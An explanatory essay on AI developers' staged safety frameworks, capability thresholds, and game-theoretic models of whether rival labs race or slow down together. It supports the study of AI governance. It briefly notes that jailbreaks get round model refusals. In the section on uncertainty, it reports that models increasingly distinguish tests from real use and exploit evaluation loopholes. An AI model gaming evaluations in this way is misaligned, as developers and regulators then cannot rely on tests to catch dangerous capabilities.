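# How AI developers can set safety commitments and staged thresholds when timelines are uncertain and competitors adapt

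## What staged safety commitments are

A staged safety commitment is an AI developer's published promise to match a model's safeguards to its capabilities. The developer specifies in advance a level of dangerous capability and the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches that level. Until then, the commitment requires little beyond regular testing. In its full form, the commitment also requires the developer to hold back a model that reaches the level before the safeguards are ready. Documents that set out these commitments are generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

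Developers build these frameworks out of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready in time.

### One commitment, step by step

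Karnofsky considers a model that can guide a novice towards a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number who could try with some hope of success.

The commitment starts from a capability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire and most developers call a capability threshold. Here, the capability is advising a malicious person in a back-and-forth conversation well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon with catastrophic effects. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make the model run.

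Each duty addresses a separate weakness. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights can undo the refusal training altogether, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would offer little protection if the weights were stolen.

A developer that cannot meet both duties should neither deploy the model nor store it. A company can hardly avoid storing a model it has just trained, so in practice it would probably have to pause further development as soon as it saw signs that the tripwire was near, according to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer.

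Staged commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about timelines can sign the same text. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can assume that the developer will pay for little beyond some tests. The commitment also helps with planning, since a company that predicts when it will reach the tripwire can work backwards to the security staff it needs now. Both benefits depend on the tests, so a person who doubts that any test would catch the capability in time has little reason to accept the commitment. Karnofsky also only assumes, for the sake of the example, that this commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Whether that holds for a real commitment depends on the particular risk.

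### The parts of a safety framework

A developer begins a framework by choosing risk domains. OpenAI tracks a capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) only if the company can measure it, it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI currently meet these criteria. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that these three areas are the most common across the industry.

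For each domain, the developer then defines one or more capability thresholds. A threshold usually describes what someone could do with the model, or what the model could do alone, and is rarely a test score. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, rely more than the others on numerical benchmarks.

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The experiment that would settle the weapons question would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and count how many in each group produce a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes, which range from laboratory exercises with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties to sets of questions about chemistry and biology. Most tests in use in 2024 were cheap ones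 that were strictly easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close. Some developers therefore act on a warning trigger, a test result set below the capability threshold so that they can finish the safeguards before a model crosses it. Testers also have to work hard to bring out a model's best performance, because a different prompt, extra training or better tools may reveal an ability that a quick test missed. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit developers to doing this.

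Safeguards are of two kinds, matching the two duties in Karnofsky's example. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests and answers automatically, set access controls for trusted users, or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights. All twelve frameworks cover deployment and eleven cover security. To check a deployment safeguard, a developer can hire a "red team" to attack it and accept the safeguard only if the attackers fail.

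These documents differ most in what happens when safeguards are late. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at its "Critical" level. At the Critical level, it also undertakes to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. These counts cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and are already somewhat out of date. METR counted Anthropic based on version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic has since replaced the pause pledge in that version.

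Every framework also provides for oversight and updates. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### From the first frameworks to the present

METR proposed the idea of staged safety commitments in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It allowed the company to deploy only models rated medium or below and to develop further only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind also had such a policy by the time of Karnofsky's primer.

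Governments then encouraged the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks of their own. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also gives a count of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require them.

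The documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was writing another. OpenAI also maintains a parallel document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach exploratory. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers largely reuse the High and Critical definitions.

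The content of the commitments has also changed since early frameworks, which paired each level with a list of controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever the controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar turn towards "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It also adds stages based on access. A model moves from research in sealed environments to use by employees and then by outside customers, with a safety review before each step, so the demands rise with access as well as capability. Arguments are more flexible than checklists, but outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to them. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

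### Where the thresholds stand

The table lists Anthropic's thresholds from version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its framework as METR describes it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Higher: replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | High: meaningfully helps novices to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle without people | Level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe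 scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | Covered as a form of misuse |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Separate set of levels |
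| Misaligned systems (AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend) | Heavy reliance, sensitive access and enough skill at subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | No threshold; related abilities are under research | Separate set of levels |

The rows differ more than they appear to. On AI research, a model could reach OpenAI's High level by being a good assistant and still be far short of Anthropic's threshold, which requires it to replace the staff or double the speed of progress. Doubling is itself a demanding standard. If a normal year's progress multiplies effective computing power by nine (threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms), Anthropic counts the rate as doubled when a single year multiplies computing power by 81, as two normal years would.

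Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic measures its higher weapons threshold against a world with the best models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look harmless next to the last. But two companies can test equally capable models in good faith and end up with different duties, and in cybersecurity one of them might have no threshold at all.

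### What a developer does not know when it makes the promise

A developer has to write these rules before it knows when a model will reach the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, had left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By September 1, OpenAI had settled the question, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level. The rule that applied dated from April 2025, when its drafters could not have known that the model was about sixteen months away. It relied on a halt to development in place of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet specified.

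A developer also cannot be sure that its tests will detect when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. According to the OpenAI compliance framework, OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. This guards against missing a danger, but means that some models may get safeguards they don't need.

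Safeguard lead time, the time a developer needs to build and check a safeguard once work on it starts, is hard to estimate when the work is research. When Karnofsky wrote, getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably without also refusing nearly everything else was an open problem, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve it by a given date. By then, Anthropic had expanded hiring across several teams just to have what it called a "reasonable chance" of finishing its next set of safeguards in time. The computing power needed to run safeguards is also uncertain. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%.

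Anthropic argues that if one company stops to build protections and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, although this hurt its competitive position. It now proposes common capability limits, which a model could pass only after its developer proves that its safeguards are adequate. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, which is a reason to check it against models and cases rather than dismiss it.

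Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They address policymakers, but a developer drafting a framework is in much the same position, and it can respond in several ways. A binding promise is a limit on the developer's own later choices that it cannot break without harming itself. Early preparation is spending now to keep a later choice open, which the strategy literature calls creating an option. Later adjustment means leaving a decision until the developer knows more, ideally under rules it has stated in advance.

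## How competitors respond when one developer slows down

A safety framework can require a developer to delay a model, but the effect of the delay depends on how rivals respond. Anthropic predicts that the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace when others delay. Researchers have built several formal models of this competition, most of them since 2025. In these models, rivals keep racing under some conditions, as Anthropic predicts, but under others a rival has its own reasons to slow down too.

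### When slowing down pays

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, offers little hope for restraint. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each team has a capability, meaning the speed it could reach with no precautions, and gives up some of that speed for safety. The winner's safety level alone determines the chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which pushes the others to cut theirs. But the teams choose their safety levels only once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down.

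*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety line, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one, so the capability of a firm at full speed always grows faster than the safety line.

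Risk depends on the more capable firm. No disaster can happen while that firm is on or below the safety line. Above the line, there is a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the line stays at risk until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Because the hazard usually rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard.

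The results follow from how much a firm loses by slowing down. Suppose both firms drop from full speed to pacing, which means moving along the safety line at speed g. Each gives up growth of (1 − g)α from its own capability but regains (1 − g)β because its rival has also slowed, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses the full (1 − g)α. Whether either slowdown is worthwhile depends on how the hazard compares with these two losses.

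Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The table lists the possible equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm gains by changing only its own plan.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only. Even a joint slowdown costs each firm more than it saves |
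| From there up to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing. Slowing is worth it together but not alone |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing. Racing everywhere is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does |

The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, so the firms are in the middle row. Each firm's payoff, relative to its starting profit, is 0.400 if both pace from the safety line and 0.345 if both race. They can still end up racing, even though each would be about 16% better off if both paced.

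Suppose a firm with a small lead is on the safety line at a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of the line, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. The leader is safe during that time, but its profit doesn't grow, because the rival's gains cancel its own. If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has to race too, without its lead. In that case, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once.

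The difference is only about 1.5%. By the same formulas, the leader would get 0.370 if the rival caught up and then paced alongside it. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of this is more than about one in six. This holds only because the lead is small. If the lead were three times as large, the leader should keep it even if the rival were certain to pace after catching up.

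Each firm paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. This threat can sustain pacing if joint pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as joint racing, which is the same condition as the lower cutoff in the table. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing remains possible even when safety progress is close to full speed.

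Whether and when a leader should pause also depends on its starting position. A leader already above the line may do best to race a little further before pausing. If safety is far behind, it never pauses, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and exposure to disaster. This is discouraging for a developer whose models are already ahead of its safeguards, since a pause makes most sense while the gap is still small.

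Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

### What rivals can see

A threat to race after a breach deters a developer only if rivals detect the breach in time. Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of advances late. Fudenberg and Koh include this lag in their model by assuming that capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only when a firm deploys it after a delay L.

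If a firm secretly speeds up from g to full speed and its rival takes L units of time to notice, the firm builds a lead of (1 − g)L. A longer lag therefore gives it a larger lead. The rival can then start racing too, but at equal speeds it never closes the gap. The cheating firm earns more from its lead until disaster strikes.

In the middle regime, pacing therefore holds only up to a critical lag. The proof requires that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. If the hazard in the example above is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the line, breaking away with no lag is worth 0.345, compared with 0.400 for pacing. Its value rises to 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 and passes 0.400 at a lag of about 0.61. These lags can't be converted to months because the units have no calendar meaning.

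The lag matters less outside the middle regime. When the hazard is too low for pacing, no amount of transparency helps. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag because each firm prefers to pace regardless of what it later learns about the other. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

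Openness has drawbacks in some models. In Armstrong et al.'s *Racing to the precipice*, teams take more risk the more they know about each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying rivals' research slows the race during development but destabilises the final "breakout" stage.

The disagreement probably arises because only some of the models leave time for rivals to retaliate. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to win. In *Strategic Preemption* the winner takes nearly everything, so a firm about to win has little to fear from rivals who start racing afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms always have later profits at stake. Transparency should therefore encourage restraint most when developers still expect to compete for years, and least when one of them believes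 it is about to win outright.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between unilateral restraint, where one developer slows while its rivals are free to continue, and a rule that binds every lab. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research, with safety research held at 5%.

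The labs compete for a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee victory. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. Delay reduces the danger by giving safety knowledge time to accumulate, which makes every later stage of capability less hazardous, but it also increases the danger because the labs spend more months at each stage.

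Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Labs that set a single research share together would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which equals their monthly discount rate. A lab racing on its own would require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again come from discounting, 0.50 from the lab counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the value of better odds of winning the race.

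With these incentives, the racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, cross the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. That rule nearly stops capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. A common rule that can delay arrival by no more than 12 months lowers the risk only to 47%.

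One lab acting alone achieves far less. The table starts from three labs at 50% research and 75% risk, and lowers one lab's share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all follow the same share | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

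A fall in risk from 75% to 57% would still matter a great deal if the numbers were right. Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab that nearly stops would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last few points. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the most capable firm, so a lab that let its rivals pass it would not reduce risk at all unless they slowed down too.

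Under Gan's formula for the prize, a restrained lab's chance of winning falls from one in three to little more than 1% if it drops to 0.06% research. At 10% research, it keeps a chance of about one in five, but the industry's risk falls by only seven points. Few companies would volunteer for either, and a joint pledge does not solve the problem because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Rivals might also respond by speeding up. When one lab slows down, every other lab has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But the remaining labs are also in closer competition, so an extra month of speed shifts the odds more, which is a reason to speed up. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would keep without winning. With four labs, the prize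 has to be worth more than eight times as much. Gan's baseline is exactly at the three-lab threshold, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals and only a large one slows them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off. This result depends largely on the commitment being convincing, because a rival that expects the firm to change course has no reason to adjust its own speed.

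### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

The 18 months in Gan's paper is an assumption, taken along with the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it cannot show that competition makes them do so.

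The 69-month figure is a real result, but it depends on how much a month of delay improves safety. Gan sets that effect so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure the AI Futures Project gave for a different policy. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

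The assumed level of risk matters almost as much. If the risk under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. Competition for the prize also explains a smaller share of the gap, 44% instead of 65%. Gan calculates these shares by removing the competition and the undercounted hazard one after the other, in both orders, and averaging the results.

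The calibration fails below a risk of about 11.8%. Slowing down then adds so little safety that impatience and the undercounted hazard push labs past 50% research even without a prize, so no strength of contest can reproduce the assumed speed. This is a problem because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but the people who run a rival lab may well believe the risk is below 11.8%.

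The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. Fitting the same 75% into less time makes each month more dangerous, so a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through the period faster. If the reward for a head start stays at its baseline value instead, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. A developer that expects a very fast takeoff should therefore expect less restraint from its rivals when it also has the least time to prepare safeguards.

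Some of the pattern holds even when the numbers change. With a 36-month takeoff, the common rule extends the period to 84 months and cuts the risk to 4%, and the contest still explains most of the gap. But the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't wait to see whether a rival keeps its word and then react. Pacing survives in Fudenberg and Koh's model because labs can do this. The 27% in the table therefore applies to unconditional restraint, and we can infer little from it about a lab that slows down and threatens to resume if the others don't follow.

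The paper is also recent. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output.

### More rivals, and richer ones

A developer can't choose how many competitors it has, but the number affects how they behave. In Gan's calibration, when two labs race, research is at 11% and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. A third lab raises the risk to 75%, and a fourth to 81%. The risk rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates.

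Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Armstrong and his co-authors likewise found in *Racing to the precipice* that more teams, and more enmity between them, can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

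Polborn (2025) found the opposite a year before co-writing the paper with Bueno de Mesquita. In that model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. If that is right, a developer learns more by studying its least careful serious rival than by counting rivals.

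Some of the disagreement comes from what modellers hold fixed when they add a lab. Gan normally assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the size of the market. Below a critical size, better-funded firms can afford more safety as well as more speed, whereas above it the extra money makes the outcome more dangerous.

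Above the critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. Convincing such a rival that the technology is dangerous would not be enough to slow it down, because it already expects a loss and staying out would not protect it.

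In these models, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A limit that applies to everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety without causing any firm to lose its place in the race. But the limit has to apply to speed. According to Gan, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the labs down because it covers safety audits, not speed.

### People playing the race

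The firms in these models calculate perfectly, but real developers act under pressure and with incomplete information. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, gives some idea of how people behave under those conditions. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a tabletop game in 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives who all want to build radically transformative AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes them playing around a table with cards and dice.

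*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over about four years. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviour, and how their own views had changed. The facilitators reported that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial. Axios saw the project as supporting the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

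This agrees with the models, but it is weak evidence for them. It is the judgement of people who ran the games, some of whom may have expected races to end badly. It doesn't include an estimate of how often others followed when a player slowed down, which is what a developer would most like to know. The players also didn't risk losing a real company. A better test would have many groups play the same short race and vary only how long it takes them to see each other's progress. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, restraint should break down more often as that delay grows.

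### What a developer has to estimate

In nearly all of these models, firms race even though each would be better off if they all slowed down. The models differ on what one firm can do about this. A slowdown by one firm is most promising when rivals can see it and respond, when a disaster would deprive them of many years of future profits, and when the lead at stake is small.

The models also differ on the effect of progress in safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress favours pacing, because a firm that stays on the safety line can then grow faster. In Gan's model, labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, bringing the risk to 66%. A developer that shares its safety techniques with rivals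 could see either effect, depending on whether the rivals were already pacing or racing.

Before it promises to slow down, a developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of the following quantities.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from its own capability and loss from a rival's (α and β) | What a slowdown costs, alone or together | Its sales after past releases, both its own and its rivals' |
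| Speed of safety progress (g) | How much growth pacing gives up | How long earlier safeguards took, compared with the time between models |
| Hazard | Whether slowing is worth the cost at all | Forecasts, which run from under 10% to 75% |
| Monitoring lag | How far a rival could get ahead unseen | The time from internal use to release for past models |
| Size of the current lead | Whether the leader can afford to let others catch up | Independent tests of the leading models |
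| Size of the prize and number of close rivals | Whether rivals slow down or speed up | How readily customers switch developers |

The hazard is the hardest to estimate, and the developer needs to know its rival's estimate as well as its own. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms see the same danger. In practice, a developer that believes the hazard is 0.9 may face a rival that believes it is 0.3. In the example above, that rival would see no reason to pace even if everyone else did. Evidence that changes the rival's mind could then do more to slow it than a further concession, and a developer that keeps its alarming test results secret gives up the chance to persuade it.

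Developers may also disagree about where the safety line is. In the model, both firms can see exactly where it is, but real developers set their own lines through capability thresholds, which use different baselines and sometimes cover different risks. One company may believe it is pacing while a competitor, using a different threshold, thinks that company is racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a rival that is behind races until it catches up, whether it then intends to slow down or keep racing. A developer that slows down and sees a competitor closing the gap therefore cannot yet tell which kind of rival it faces. If the developer speeds up again at that point, it may end a slowdown that the competitor was about to join.

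## Choosing between binding promises, early preparation and later adjustment

A developer that cannot predict how its rivals will behave must still decide how much its safety framework should rely on binding promises, early preparation or later adjustment. Economists and planners have studied all three, mostly for businesses and public works, and their results apply only partly to AI.

One framework can combine binding promises, early preparation and later adjustment, as long as readers can tell which parts are promises and which are plans. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that labs explain how they would act in various situations but keep these plans separate from binding commitments.

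### Why a company would tie its own hands

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up a choice can be a gain. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has less hope of driving it off. This works only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone and the army can't quickly rebuild it. A safety promise can influence rivals in the same way. It can also restrain the developer's own managers, who, by the time the promise applies, may feel strong pressure to release a model.

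Schelling also observed that a promise, unlike a threat, burdens the party that made it when it succeeds rather than when it fails. A developer that threatens to resume racing if a rival cheats loses nothing while the rival behaves. But a developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model starts losing sales as soon as it holds the model back. Its managers will most want to reconsider then, so their goodwill at signing is weak evidence that they will comply.

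Companies also become committed without promising anything. In *Commitment* (1991), the business strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat traced this to money sunk in specialised assets, opportunities that a company cannot reopen once it has passed them up, the time it takes to change course, and inertia. For safeguards, the time it takes to change course matters most. Without ever deciding to, a developer may reach a threshold before it has started work on the safeguards, and it must then either delay for as long as they take to prepare or go ahead without them.

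### What waiting is worth

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) shows why a company may gain by postponing even a profitable step. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 today. The extra $173 comes from avoiding an investment that the firm could not recover if the price fell.

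Waiting has this value only if the firm learns something while it waits and the opportunity is still there. Han Smit and Lenos Trigeorgis combined options theory with game theory in *Strategic Investment* (2004) to account for competitors who may take the opportunity first. Suppose a rival might build a factory during the year and capture the whole market. If the chance of this is above about 22%, the firm should build today, even though the price is as uncertain as before. In their analysis, an early investment is also worth more if it leads a rival to hold back, and less if it provokes the rival to compete harder.

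An AI developer faces two losses that it may be unable to reverse. If it deploys a model that helps someone release a pathogen, no later safeguard can undo the deaths. If it waits and a rival takes the lead, it may never regain that lead. Options theory favors waiting if the analyst counts only the first loss, and deploying if the analyst counts only the second. The developer's own assessment is also skewed toward deploying, because it bears most of the loss from falling behind while outsiders bear most of the harm from misuse.

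Early preparation partly avoids this conflict. A developer can start work on a safeguard without exposing anyone to a dangerous model or delaying a release, but the work uses staff and computing power that could have gone to products or capability research.

### Matching the plan to the uncertainty

The right mix also depends on what a company still doesn't know after doing the best analysis it can. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) divides this remaining uncertainty into four levels. At level 1, a single forecast is good enough to act on. At level 2, one of a few distinct outcomes will occur, such as a bill passing or failing. At level 3, the outcome could fall anywhere within a range, and at level 4, managers may not be able to identify the variables that matter. After the financial crisis, Courtney told McKinsey Quarterly that most important decisions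 are at levels 3 and 4.

Predicting the arrival of a capability threshold is a level 3 problem at best. According to Courtney and colleagues, managers at this level can't calculate a strategy's expected value because they have no complete list of outcomes and probabilities. They can still check how a plan performs in four or five scenarios.

Courtney and colleagues also distinguish moves by their payoffs. A big bet pays well in some futures and loses heavily in others. A no-regrets move pays off in every future, while an option costs little and may pay a lot. For example, chemical companies facing an unproven process often buy the right to license it within a set period, or convert only some of their plants.

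Protecting model weights from theft is close to a no-regrets move for an AI developer, because the weights are valuable even if no model ever becomes dangerous. Designing a safeguard and hiring the people to build it creates an option for later, while promising to stop at a threshold whatever rivals do is a big bet.

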